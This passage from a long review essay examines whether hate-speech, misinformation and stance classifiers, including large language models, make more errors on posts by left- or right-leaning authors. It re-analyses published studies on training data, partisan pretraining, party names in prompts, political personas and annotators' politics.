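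2. They found users who had retweeted at least four of the seven accounts on one side, and other accounts that these users often retweeted.
3. They collected tweets from both networks, plus a politically neutral sample, and matched the topics to those of the original harmless tweets.
4. They replaced a third, two thirds or all of the original harmless tweets with left-wing, right-wing or neutral ones, and trained a classifier on each version.

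With all the harmless tweets replaced, the average F1 score was 84.8% for the neutral version, 83.1% for the left-wing version and 78.7% for the right-wing version. The right-wing version was already significantly worse than the others when a third of the tweets had been replaced.

Wich and colleagues tested each classifier on the same mix of tweets that it had trained on, so their results don't show how a classifier trained on one side treats the other. The right-wing version was trained on nearly 7,000 right-wing tweets marked harmless, but it was still the worst at distinguishing such tweets from offensive ones. Having many examples from a side was not enough to guarantee good results for it.

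Wich and colleagues suggest that much of the offensive material may have been right-wing, which would have given the harmless and offensive tweets a shared vocabulary and made them harder to separate. They could not confirm this because they had no information about the politics of the offensive tweets. They also say that the experiment cannot show that right-wing bias does more damage than left-wing bias.

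A more serious objection is that nobody checked whether the new tweets were harmless. Wich and colleagues reasoned that members of a network would have reported anything that broke its norms, and that Twitter would have deleted it. Garg and colleagues are not convinced that the political tweets can all be treated as non-toxic. People in a radical network may well tolerate abuse of their opponents. If the right-wing tweets contained more abuse than the left-wing ones, the right-wing classifier would have learned from worse labels, and some of its apparent mistakes would have been correct classifications.

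One offensive tweet illustrates how vocabulary can matter. It mocked "Gutmenschen", a sarcastic word for do-gooders that the German right often uses. The left-wing and neutral classifiers gave the tweet probabilities of 54% and 53% of being offensive, but the right-wing classifier gave it 9%. The word appeared 54 times in the right-wing data, where every tweet containing it counted as harmless, and 38 times in the left-wing data. That difference is small enough that frequency may not be the whole explanation.

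The other tweet was a harmless complaint that Angela Merkel would have been gone long ago if people could elect the chancellor directly. The left-wing classifier gave it a 96% probability of being offensive, compared with 35% for the neutral one and 10% for the right-wing one. The word "Kanzler" (chancellor), which never appeared in the left-wing harmless tweets, slightly raised the left-wing classifier's estimate, and "Merkel" raised it much more.

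In both cases, a classifier treated words as less suspicious if they had often appeared in harmless tweets in its training data. A writing style could come to be treated as safe or suspicious in this way, but two tweets cannot show how often this happens. Wich and colleagues did not report error rates for left-wing and right-wing authors on a common test set.

### Slanted pretraining text

Most modern classifiers begin as general language models. During pretraining, a model learns to predict missing or upcoming words in a large collection of unlabelled text. Developers then fine-tune it on a smaller set of labelled examples. If the pretraining text leans to one political side, the associations learned from it could remain in the finished classifier even when the labelled examples are balanced.

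Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, tested this with RoBERTa, a language model that many researchers use to build classifiers. They collected left-leaning and right-leaning news articles, and posts from left-leaning and right-leaning Reddit forums. They wanted to know whether ordinary political text could cause bias, and filtered out potentially hateful material to avoid creating hateful models. They then continued pretraining a separate copy of RoBERTa on each of the four collections and fine-tuned each copy on the same labelled examples with the same settings.

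The researchers used the political compass test, a questionnaire of 62 statements, to check whether the models had picked up political leanings. They had RoBERTa fill the gap in "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "oppose". On a social scale from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative), the original model scored 2.97, and after training on left-leaning Reddit posts it scored −3.03. Most of the other shifts were relatively small.

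The classifiers' overall scores, in balanced accuracy, were as follows:

| Extra pretraining text | Hate speech | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 88.8% |
| Left-leaning news | 88.8% | 88.6% |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 88.8% | 87.8% |
| Right-leaning news | 88.5% | 86.5% |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.3% | 86.0% |

The four partisan models were within half a point of each other on one hate speech dataset and within one point on another. On misinformation, the right-leaning models did clearly worse. For the Reddit models, a shortage of text does not explain the gap, since the right-leaning posts contained about a third more words and word fragments in total than the left-leaning ones.

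The scores also don't show that right-wing views caused the decline. Feng and colleagues collected politically centrist text but did not build classifiers from it. Without that comparison, it is hard to separate the effect of politics from the effect of extra training on a narrower kind of writing.

### Results by target of the hate speech

Feng and colleagues also divided the hate speech results by target. These are the accuracies:

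| Target | Left news | Left Reddit | Right news | Right Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9% | 89.8% | 88.8% | 88.0% |
| Muslims | 90.0% | 89.9% | 88.7% | 89.3% |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2% | 90.0% | 88.9% | 88.4% |
| Jews | 89.9% | 89.5% | 89.7% | 89.0% |
| Asian people | 91.6% | 90.7% | 90.6% | 89.7% |
| Latino people | 91.3% | 91.2% | 90.0% | 89.3% |
| Women | 86.8% | 87.4% | 86.4% | 86.0% |
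| Christians | 87.8% | 87.7% | 89.6% | 87.7% |
| Men | 85.6% | 86.2% | 86.9% | 83.7% |
| White people | 86.2% | 85.1% | 86.4% | 86.9% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that left-leaning models are better at detecting hate against widely recognised minorities, while right-leaning models tend to be better at detecting hate against dominant groups such as men and white people. The first half of this conclusion fits the table well. For six of the ten targets, both left-leaning models beat both right-leaning ones.

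The evidence for the second half is weaker. Hate against white people was the only category where both right-leaning models did better, and one of them was ahead by about a tenth of a point. The model trained on right-leaning news was the best on hate against men, but the one trained on right-leaning Reddit was the worst by almost two points. On hate against Christians, training on right-leaning news again helped, but training on right-leaning Reddit worked no better than training on left-leaning Reddit.

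It would be easy to assume that the right-leaning models missed more hate against minorities. The precision and recall figures in the paper's appendix suggest otherwise. Here they are for five of the targets, averaged over the two left-leaning and the two right-leaning models:

| Target | Recall, left models | Recall, right models | Precision, left models | Precision, right models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
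| Black people | 85.8% | 86.3% | 81.6% | 77.8% |
| Muslims | 85.8% | 87.4% | 81.4% | 78.1% |
| LGBTQ+ people | 84.0% | 83.9% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Christians | 74.1% | 80.6% | 81.9% | 80.4% |
| White people | 74.1% | 72.8% | 78.2% | 81.5% |

The right-leaning models caught about as much hate against Black people, Muslims and LGBTQ+ people as the left-leaning ones, but they were less accurate because they wrongly flagged more harmless posts. In the Black category, the false positive rate works out at about 8% for the left-leaning news model and 12% for the right-leaning Reddit model. The models expected to do better caught substantially more hate against only one of these five targets, Christians.

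These figures are about targets, so they don't reveal how accurate the models were for either side's authors.

### Results by source of the misinformation

For misinformation, Feng and colleagues grouped the test articles by outlet. They conclude that models were stricter about misinformation from the opposing side and less sensitive to it from their own. In one example, both left-leaning models accepted a false article quoting Bernie Sanders on water bills in Flint, while both right-leaning models rejected it. On this account, pretraining on a side's text makes a classifier more lenient towards that side.

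The test set contained 5,911 articles, but the results for individual outlets rest on far fewer. For *National Review*, the accuracies were 96.30% and 92.59%, which is what 26 and 25 correct answers out of 27 would give. The same calculation works for every outlet, and the sample sizes it gives also reproduce the published precision and recall. These are the smallest samples that fit, with the number of articles each model got wrong:

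| Outlet | Articles | Left news | Left Reddit | Right news | Right Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Huffington Post* | 142 | 15 | 16 | 15 | 13 |
| *New York Times* | 158 | 22 | 26 | 21 | 21 |
| CNN | 185 | 23 | 28 | 20 | 17 |
| NPR | 77 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 12 |
| *Guardian* | 45 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| **Left-leaning outlets** | **607** | **76** | **83** | **69** | **70** |
| Fox News | 87 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 7 |
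| *Washington Examiner* | 28 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Breitbart | 46 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| *Washington Times* | 34 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| *National Review* | 27 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **Right-leaning outlets** | **222** | **19** | **23** | **27** | **21** |

The totals mostly fit the pattern that Feng and colleagues describe. The right-leaning models made fewer mistakes than the left-leaning models on left-leaning outlets, and the left-leaning news model made fewer than the right-leaning news model on right-leaning outlets. But the two Reddit models made almost the same number of mistakes on right-leaning outlets, and results for individual outlets often break the pattern. For example, the right-leaning Reddit model was the worst on NPR, and the left-leaning Reddit model was the worst on Breitbart.

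Many of the differences amount to a few articles. The largest within a matched pair is on left-leaning outlets, where one Reddit model made 13 more mistakes than the other out of 607 articles. Both models labelled the same articles, so by the usual test this difference is statistically significant only if there were no more than 44 articles that only one model got right. The published tables don't show how many there were.

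The types of mistake are also a poor fit for leniency. A lenient model should miss more false articles from its own side but wrongly flag fewer true ones. The precision and recall figures give these counts:

| Model | False articles missed, left outlets (of 264) | True articles flagged, left outlets (of 343) | False articles missed, right outlets (of 111) | True articles flagged, right outlets (of 111) |
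|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left news | 50 | 26 | 9 | 10 |
| Left Reddit | 55 | 28 | 15 | 8 |
| Right news | 46 | 23 | 15 | 12 |
| Right Reddit | 55 | 15 | 13 | 8 |

On left-leaning outlets, the two Reddit models missed the same number of false articles, but the left-leaning model did worse because it wrongly flagged 28 true articles, while the other flagged 15. Each news model missed more false articles and wrongly flagged more true ones on its own side's outlets than the opposing news model did. Leniency toward a model's own side would lead it to miss more false articles but wrongly flag fewer true ones, and none of the four comparisons fits that pattern.

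This assumes that the appendix figures labelled as misinformation recall are for false articles, the natural reading. If they are for true articles, the two kinds of mistake are reversed, and the Reddit models' results on left-leaning outlets would support leniency after all.

The ten outlets also account for only 829 of the 5,911 test articles. On those 829, the right-leaning Reddit model made the fewest mistakes of the four, although it had the lowest score on the whole test set. Its low overall score must therefore have come from articles by other sources, for which no breakdown is available.

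### Which side ordinary pretraining text favours

Feng and colleagues chose partisan text on purpose, so their experiment does not show which way the training text of ordinary language models leans. They also gave the political compass test to 14 existing models. Google's older BERT model and its variants were generally more socially conservative than OpenAI's GPT models. The researchers suggest this is partly because early models were trained heavily on books, while later ones were trained mostly on web pages, which tend to be more liberal.

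This is an inference from the models' answers, not a count of left-leaning and right-leaning text. Feng and colleagues note that training on human feedback could also explain part of the difference. Even a reliable count would not be enough to predict an accuracy gap. In their experiment, models trained on left-leaning text made fewer mistakes on some right-leaning outlets and more on left-leaning ones, the opposite of what we would expect if familiarity always helped.

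### From outlets and targets to authors

Right-leaning authors supplied 53% of Fulay and Roy's labelled posts, but the classifier was two points less accurate for them, a gap that could be due to chance. This rules out the idea that the side with more examples always does better, but more examples could still help, because the imbalance was so slight. On the invented curve used earlier, having 2,347 posts instead of 2,052 would lower the error for the right by only about 0.3 points, far too little to detect with their test set.

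The evidence is strongest for two claims. Experiments on non-political groups show that adding training examples from a group can reduce errors on that group, with diminishing returns. Feng and colleagues show that changing only the pretraining text can change a classifier's errors, both for misinformation overall and, less securely, for particular targets and outlets. Verhoeven and colleagues' results make it likely that leaving all of one side's publishers out of the training data seriously harms performance, though they don't show how much of the drop is due to politics.

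Labels suited to one party's slang, or hateful examples drawn mostly from one party's supporters, could plausibly cause an accuracy gap between left-leaning and right-leaning authors, but both explanations remain conjecture. The evidence for the first comes from differences between countries, and Wich and colleagues' design cannot confirm the second.

A direct test would use hateful and harmless posts by both left-leaning and right-leaning authors, labelled by annotators who understand both sides' slang. Researchers would train one classifier on each side's posts and a third on an equal mix, using the same total number of posts for each, and test all three on new authors from both sides. If accuracy depends on familiarity, each one-sided classifier should do best on the side it was trained on. If one side's posts are harder to classify, all three should do worse on that side. The researchers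 could then replace one side's harmless posts in the training data with the other side's and see whether the false positive rate rises for the side whose harmless posts were removed.

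## Whether large language models err differently by party

Instead of training a classifier, a researcher can give a large language model a post and a description of each category, then ask which category fits. The prompt may include an example of each category, but there is no training set for the task that could contain too few of one side's posts. Any slant has to come from the pretraining text (as in Feng and colleagues' experiments), the later tuning that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, or the prompt.

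Later tuning usually rewards answers that people prefer, so it can also pass those people's views on to the model. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) reviews studies in which most leading models leaned left on highly polarized topics. But a leaning in a model's opinions doesn't show whose posts it misclassifies. Careful definitions in the prompt may not remove a slant, because the model might still apply a meaning it learned earlier. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) investigates this possibility.

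A model may be able to infer authors' politics from their posts even when their names are removed. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) examined the numbers that Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, computes internally as it processes text. Across 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress, these numbers separated Republican from Democratic tweets with an AUC of 0.945. However, politicians are the easiest authors to sort by party, and a model that represents an author's party may not use it when classifying.

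### Speeches in the German parliament

The most detailed results by author's party concern German politicians. Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration*, tested whether models could recognise solidarity with migrants. Each text was a sentence mentioning migrants, plus the three sentences on either side. Student assistants labelled 2,184 texts as solidarity (willingness to share resources), anti-solidarity (restriction or exclusion), mixed or neither, and the majority label served as the reference. The models did not receive the speaker's name or party.

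The breakdown by party covers 975 texts from 1990 onward and four models: OpenAI's GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120B, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B. Each cell below gives macro F1, then weighted F1, which weights each label by how common it is in that party's speeches.

| Party | Texts | GPT-5 | gpt-oss | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left Party | 109 | 0.71 / 0.92 | 0.38 / 0.83 | 0.51 / 0.83 | 0.35 / 0.70 |
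| Greens | 142 | 0.60 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.81 | 0.45 / 0.76 | 0.37 / 0.67 |
| SPD (centre-left) | 199 | 0.53 / 0.75 | 0.45 / 0.69 | 0.44 / 0.68 | 0.44 / 0.67 |
| FDP (liberal) | 82 | 0.57 / 0.72 | 0.58 / 0.70 | 0.62 / 0.74 | 0.47 / 0.62 |
| CDU/CSU (centre-right) | 322 | 0.58 / 0.67 | 0.57 / 0.68 | 0.55 / 0.63 | 0.57 / 0.66 |
| AfD (right-wing) | 121 | 0.42 / 0.81 | 0.42 / 0.76 | 0.54 / 0.79 | 0.38 / 0.77 |

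By weighted F1, three of the four models did worst on the CDU/CSU, and none did worst on the AfD. The mix of positions in each party's speeches probably explains much of this. Kostikova and colleagues estimate that 89% of the Left Party's statements about migrants since 2009 expressed solidarity and 83% of the AfD's expressed anti-solidarity, so a program that gave every text from a party the same label would do well on either. It would do worse on the CDU/CSU, whose statements were 48% solidarity and 27% anti-solidarity, with the rest mixed or neither.

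Under macro F1, which counts all labels equally, GPT-5's result for the AfD falls from third place to last because some labels were rare. The annotators found only eight solidarity statements by AfD speakers, three anti-solidarity statements by Greens and two by the Left Party.

GPT-5 labelled only three AfD texts as solidarity. Even if all three were correct, it would have found three of the eight true cases, a recall with a 95% interval from 14% to 69%. It labelled four Left Party texts as anti-solidarity. Its F1 for that label would be 0.67 if those four included both true cases and 0.33 if they included one. Because macro F1 averages over four labels, that one text would change it by 0.08, which is more than many of the differences in the table.

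### Which mistakes the models made

The direction of error is easier to establish, because it doesn't depend only on the rare cases. For the three models other than GPT-5, Kostikova and colleagues counted the texts wrongly labelled anti-solidarity. They also compared each model's total for that label with the annotators' total. Combining the two gives the number of anti-solidarity statements that each model missed:

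| Party | gpt-oss: wrongly labelled / missed | Llama: wrongly labelled / missed | Qwen: wrongly labelled / missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left Party | 7 / 0 | 16 / 0 | 27 / 0 |
| Greens | 4 / 2 | 15 / 2 | 27 / 1 |
| SPD | 18 / 9 | 12 / 14 | 19 / 11 |
| FDP | 7 / 4 | 6 / 6 | 16 / 3 |
| CDU/CSU | 29 / 33 | 19 / 59 | 29 / 35 |
| AfD | 9 / 18 | 8 / 16 | 12 / 10 |

Qwen wrongly applied the label to 27 of the Left Party's 107 texts that did not fit it, a false positive rate of 25%. The 95% interval is 18% to 34%, so the problem is real even though few of the party's texts did fit the label.

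Most of these mistakes happened because Left Party and Green speakers often describe anti-migrant views in order to attack them, and the models sometimes treated those views as the speaker's own. When Kostikova and colleagues checked the wrongly labelled texts by hand, they found that this explained 24 of Qwen's 27 mistakes on the Left Party and 23 of its 27 on the Greens, but only one of its 12 on the AfD.

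Something similar could happen with social media users who quote their opponents. *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse* (2026) reports that some neutral Reddit posts may have been mislabeled because they quoted other people's posts.

Qwen may still have been more likely to mislabel neutral or supportive statements as anti-solidarity when they came from the AfD than when they came from the Left Party. If about 83% of the AfD's texts in the sample were anti-solidarity, as in its speeches overall, only about 20 were not. Qwen wrongly labelled 12 of those, a false positive rate of roughly 60%. These mistakes hardly affected the AfD's total because the party made few such statements.

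The totals matter more to a researcher comparing parties. According to the three models' combined labels, 12.6% of the Left Party's statements since 2009 were anti-solidarity, compared with 6.5% of the SPD's. After a statistical correction based on the human labels, the figures were 2.1% and 2.4%. Without the correction, a researcher would have concluded that the Left Party was almost twice as likely as the SPD to oppose solidarity with migrants.

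GPT-5 had much less of this problem. It applied the anti-solidarity label to as many Green texts as the annotators did, and to two more Left Party texts than they did. Mistakes can cancel out in these totals, but GPT-5's high weighted F1 for both parties suggests that it made few. Its largest discrepancy was on the AfD, where it applied the label to ten texts too many. Llama and gpt-oss applied it to eight and nine too few, so the models did not all err in the same direction on the right.

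GPT-5 dates from 2025, and a limited search found no test that breaks down a newer model's results by the author's party. GPT-5's results for the Greens and the Left Party come closest to a null result, but they concern politicians' speeches on one subject and may not hold for ordinary users' posts.

### When the text names a party

Kostikova and colleagues withheld the speaker's party, but a prompt that includes a username, profile or party name may reveal it. In *LLMs as annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025) tested how naming a party affects the labels. They took 200 statements on immigration that named no party from Austrian election manifestos, and made four more versions of each by inserting a party name. For example, they changed "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" to begin "We Greens stand for". Two OpenAI models and two Llama models labelled every version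 as positive, negative or neutral towards immigration.

Since the rest of the statement stayed the same, any consistent change must come from the party name:

| Party named | Change in "positive" labels | Change in "negative" labels |
|---|---|---|
| Greens | +13.9 points | −10.9 points |
| Social Democrats (centre-left) | +6.7 points | −5.6 points |
| Freedom Party (far right) | −15.9 points | +17.2 points |

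Naming the centre-right People's Party had a smaller negative effect. When human coders labelled the same statements in an earlier experiment, only the names of the Greens and the Freedom Party affected their labels. A preprint of the study, *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024), uses the same statistical model to compare the effects on people and language models. Naming the Greens raised the probability of a positive label by 22 points for people and 46 points for language models. Vallejo Vera and Driggers report that the effect remained when they told the models to ignore party labels.

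The party name can help a model interpret an ambiguous statement. A vague promise of "objective" immigration policy may well mean something more restrictive from the Freedom Party than from the Greens. Suppose the Freedom Party makes 100 ambiguous statements, of which 80 are negative in context and 20 are positive. A model that guesses at random gets about 50 right. One that relies on the party name and labels them all negative gets 80 right, but it misclassifies all 20 positive statements, so it does worse on authors who depart from the party line.

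The name of the target can have a similar effect. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) describes an experiment that put different politicians' names into the same sentences and asked models how positive each sentence was about the person. It compared results by the politician named, not by the author of the text. The models gave more positive labels to left-leaning politicians and more negative ones to far-right figures, and the bias was stronger in larger models.

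### Models with a political persona

A prompt can also tell the model to answer as a particular kind of person. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, used such prompts to study how political views affect hate speech detection. They took 200,000 short descriptions of imaginary people, had each model complete the political compass test as each person, and selected 400 with extreme results. The models then answered as those people to classify 10,000 texts.

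Accuracy barely changed. On average, the personas raised it by between 0.3 and 1.3 percentage points compared with an ordinary prompt. But the kinds of error depended on the persona's politics:

| Model | Persona | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Authoritarian right | 79.2% | 68.7% | 51.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Libertarian left | 78.3% | 72.0% | 49.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Authoritarian right | 81.4% | 74.2% | 55.5% |
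| Qwen 2.5 32B | Libertarian left | 80.3% | 79.6% | 53.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Authoritarian right | 78.9% | 73.8% | 51.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Libertarian left | 77.9% | 83.5% | 49.5% |

For the largest model, recall was almost ten percentage points higher with the libertarian-left personas, but accuracy was one point lower. These figures imply that about 22% of the texts were hateful. With those personas, the model correctly flagged about 210 more hateful texts but also wrongly flagged about 310 more harmless ones. These changes nearly cancel out in the accuracy figure, though they would matter to the people who wrote the texts.

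Civelli and colleagues also tested 688 Reddit posts attacking political groups. Every post in this set was hateful, so accuracy and recall are the same thing, and here accuracy did move. These are the shares that two of the models detected with economically left-wing and right-wing personas:

| Target of the hate | Llama 8B, left persona | Llama 8B, right persona | Llama 70B, left persona | Llama 70B, right persona |
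|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wingers | 60.5% | 42.0% | 61.2% | 41.4% |
| Democrats | 54.8% | 41.5% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| Right-wingers | 56.6% | 42.5% | 63.1% | 75.9% |
| Republicans | 51.2% | 40.6% | 55.5% | 68.0% |

With a left-wing persona, the smaller model flagged more hate against everyone. The larger model flagged more hate against whichever side the persona belonged to, and so did Qwen, though less strongly. A general tendency to flag more posts could explain the smaller model's results, but not those of the other two, which reversed depending on the target. Because the set contained no harmless posts, the experiment can't show whether false flags also increased.

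If 90% of each side's hateful posts are about the other side, this gap by target can also produce a gap by author. Based on its rates for posts about left-wingers and right-wingers, the larger model with the right-wing persona would catch 72% of hateful posts by left-leaning users and 45% of those by right-leaning users. With the left-wing persona, it would catch 63% and 61%. A platform that used the right-wing persona would therefore have a large gap by author, even though the prompt never mentioned authors.

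A more recent experiment found smaller effects on hate speech classification. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) varied the wording of the personas and instructions across many prompts for eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families. The political persona shifted the estimated probability that a text was hateful by a standard deviation of at most 0.13. They call this modest, but it could change the label of a post close to the threshold.

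Personas reduced accuracy more when the models classified texts as positive or negative about a topic. Compared with an ordinary prompt, accuracy fell by 9.9 points with left-wing personas, 11.1 with right-wing ones and 2.6 with centrist ones. Debevc and colleagues suggest that a strong political role pulls the model towards its own view of the issue and away from what the text expresses. With only 30 topics, the falls for left-wing and right-wing personas amount to three or four topics on average, and the difference between them is far too small to mean anything.

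These experiments show that a prompt can create a political slant, but not how large the slant is when the prompt doesn't ask for one, because the researchers deliberately chose extreme roles.

### Strong opinions labelled neutral

A model can also treat the two sides' authors unequally without favouring either side's opinions. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, had three small open models label 280 tweets about abortion as for, against or neutral. Human labellers marked 67.5% of the tweets as against abortion. Zephyr applied that label to 27.9%, and Mistral and Qwen 2.5 each applied it to 43.9%. All three models used the neutral label too often.

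These percentages are shares of all tweets, not the models' recall, but they limit how high that recall can be. Of the tweets, 189 opposed abortion, and Zephyr labelled only 78 that way. Even if all 78 labels were correct, it missed about 59% of the opposing tweets. The other two models missed at least 35%.

Kotte also tried other prompts. Telling Mistral to be safe and fair lowered its figure from 43.9% to 37.1%, while letting it reason first raised it to 53.9%. No prompt brought any of the models close to the true figure. The same models made different mistakes on hate speech, so how a model errs on one task is a poor guide to how it errs on another. Mistral wrongly flagged 60% of the harmless tweets, and Zephyr's estimate of how many tweets were hateful was exactly right only because its misses and false flags cancelled out.

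The study didn't group the tweets by author, but an invented example shows how softening could produce an accuracy gap. Suppose a model correctly labels 60% of tweets against abortion and 90% of all others, whoever wrote them. Conservatives oppose abortion in 80% of their tweets and liberals in 20% of theirs:

accuracy for conservatives = 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 90% = 66%

accuracy for liberals = 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 90% = 84%

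The 18-point gap equals the difference in how often the two groups use the category (60 points here) multiplied by the difference in recall between that category and the rest (30 points, or 0.3). The gap is zero if either difference is zero.

The errors would also make the groups look more alike. If the model mislabels the missed tweets as neutral and never wrongly applies the "against" label, it will find opposition in 48% of conservatives' tweets and 12% of liberals', a difference of 36 points instead of the true 60.

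Whether a model errs more on one party's posts depends on whether it mislabels both sides' opinions as neutral equally often. In *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse*, a classifier labelled 40% of the posts in each of two opposed categories as neutral and confused the categories with each other less than 2% of the time. Errors like these would produce no accuracy gap between two equally opinionated groups, whichever category each preferred. If one group were less opinionated, the classifier would be more accurate for that group, assuming it did better on neutral posts.

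Some models make the opposite mistake. *PolitiSky24* (2025), a dataset of Bluesky users' views on Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, includes a test in which the model's main error was labelling neutral material as favourable, which it did in 19.2% of the cases with no stance. This error would mostly affect people who post about a candidate without taking a side, such as journalists. It would affect left-leaning and right-leaning users unequally only if one group posted this way more often.

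## Whose judgement counts as the correct label

The accuracy gap can depend on who labelled the test set, and changing the annotators can reverse it. Research on this problem mostly compares groups of annotators, so it doesn't directly show how well a classifier performs on text by different groups of authors.

### One set of predictions, two panels

Suppose a left-leaning panel and a right-leaning panel both label 100 posts by left-leaning authors and 100 by right-leaning authors. They agree on most posts, but only the right-leaning panel considers swearing with no target offensive, and only the left-leaning panel considers certain politely worded remarks about race offensive. The classifier has learned to detect swearwords, so it flags the swearing but not the polite remarks.

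| Posts | Left-leaning authors | Right-leaning authors | Who agrees with the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisputed, classified correctly | 80 | 74 | Both panels |
| Undisputed, misclassified | 12 | 8 | Neither panel |
| Swearing with no target | 6 | 2 | Right-leaning panel |
| Polite remarks about race | 2 | 16 | Right-leaning panel |

The accuracies are then:

| Whose labels | Left-leaning authors | Right-leaning authors |
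|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning panel | 80% | 74% |
| Right-leaning panel | 88% | 92% |

The classifier is six points less accurate for right-leaning authors when scored against the left-leaning panel's labels, but four points more accurate for them when scored against the right-leaning panel's labels.

Each panel finds the classifier less accurate for the other side's authors, whereas in the earlier example of posts attacking the opposing camp, each panel found it less accurate for its own side's authors. An auditor therefore can't predict which way the gap will move without knowing what the annotators disagree about.

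### How annotators' politics affect their labels

The disagreements in this example resemble real ones. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked Americans to rate how offensive and how racist they found social media posts. In the first of two studies, 641 people rated the same 15 posts, of which five had anti-Black content, five were in African-American English and five contained swearwords. In the second, 173 people rated 571 posts, with two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators assigned to each post.

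This table shows how the ratings were related to conservatism. A positive number means conservatives gave higher ratings than liberals. The first column contains correlations and the second contains regression coefficients, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

| Posts and rating | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Black, rated racist | −0.44 | Not significant |
| Anti-Black, rated offensive | −0.37 | Not significant |
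| African-American English, rated racist | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.21 |
| African-American English, rated offensive | Not significant | 0.14 |
| Swearwords, rated offensive | 0.17 | Not tested separately |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation it accounts for. In the first study, politics accounted for about 19% of the variation in how racist people found the anti-Black posts, but only 3% in how offensive they found the swearing. Scores on a questionnaire about racist beliefs accounted for 33% of the variation in the racism ratings. These scores were also related to the ratings of anti-Black posts in the second study, but politics was not. Party may therefore partly stand in for more specific attitudes, though the second study had fewer annotators and could have missed a moderate effect of politics.

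In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, Weerasooriya, Dutta and colleagues (2023) selected 2,310 political YouTube comments on news videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC, including 600 that contained the word "abortion" and 600 that contained "gun". About 20 people labelled each comment, including at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six independents.

The researchers measured agreement between the groups with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. If two groups each called half of the comments offensive, a kappa of 0.34 would mean they gave the same label to about 67% of all comments, compared with 50% by chance.

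| Groups compared | General comments | Abortion | Guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats and Republicans | 0.34 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Democrats and independents | 0.43 | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| Independents and Republicans | 0.39 | 0.36 | −0.03 |

The exact figures are uncertain, because a chart in the same paper gives 0.28 for Democrats and Republicans and 0.32 for Democrats and independents. The general comments were also unusually difficult. Nine offensive-speech classifiers had split almost evenly on a third of them, compared with about a tenth of all comments on these channels.

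The abortion results look partisan, since independents agreed fairly well with Republicans and hardly at all with Democrats. The gun results are harder to explain, because kappa was near zero for every pair of groups. If the two parties had taken opposite views, their kappa would have been clearly negative, and independents would probably have resembled one of them. The labels may have been noisy, or nearly all the comments may have received the same label, which can push kappa towards zero even when people mostly agree.

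Republicans marked 94% of general comments containing a common swearword as offensive, compared with 88% for Democrats. This matches the findings of Sap and colleagues on swearing.

### Which annotators the models agree with

If annotators' politics affect their labels, a classifier trained on one party's labels could learn that party's standards. Pofcher, Homan and colleagues (2025), in *Hope vs. Hate*, tested this with 3,750 YouTube comments on news about LGBTQ+ people. One Democrat, one Republican and one independent labelled each comment as positive towards LGBTQ+ people, negative, neutral or irrelevant. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of Meta's Llama 3 on each group's labels and ran all three on 150,000 new comments.

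| Groups compared | Kappa between annotators | Kappa between models trained on their labels |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats and independents | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Democrats and Republicans | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Independents and Republicans | 0.40 | 0.57 |

The models agreed with one another more than the people did, probably because training averages out individual differences. But the political pattern remained, and the Republican-trained model differed most from the other two. For instance, it gave a positive label to a comment defending transphobia, which the other two labelled negative.

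Pofcher and colleagues also tested three models without fine-tuning them, and scored the same predictions against each group's labels:

| Model | Accuracy by Democrats' labels | By independents' labels | By Republicans' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 59.6% | 58.6% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 51.4% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 53.5% | 52.6% | 49.5% |

All three models agreed least with Republicans, three to four points less than with Democrats. For each model, the gap between the parties was largest on comments labelled positive.

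The models may have reflected the Democrats' views more closely, or the Republicans may have labelled less consistently, which would lower any model's agreement with them. Inconsistent labels could also make the Republican-trained model less like the others. Having a second Republican label each comment would help to separate these two explanations. Each party's labels came from only about 125 people, who labelled 30 comments each, so a few unusual annotators could have shifted the results. The models are all from 2024, and newer ones may differ.

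The classifiers tested by Weerasooriya and colleagues showed no such tilt. On the general comments, agreement between their majority verdict and the annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.23 for Republicans, 0.19 for Democrats and 0.17 for independents. These were older models, most of them trained on labelled examples to detect offensive language. They often relied on profanity, which may have made them agree slightly more with annotators who object to swearing.

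### Results for groups other than parties

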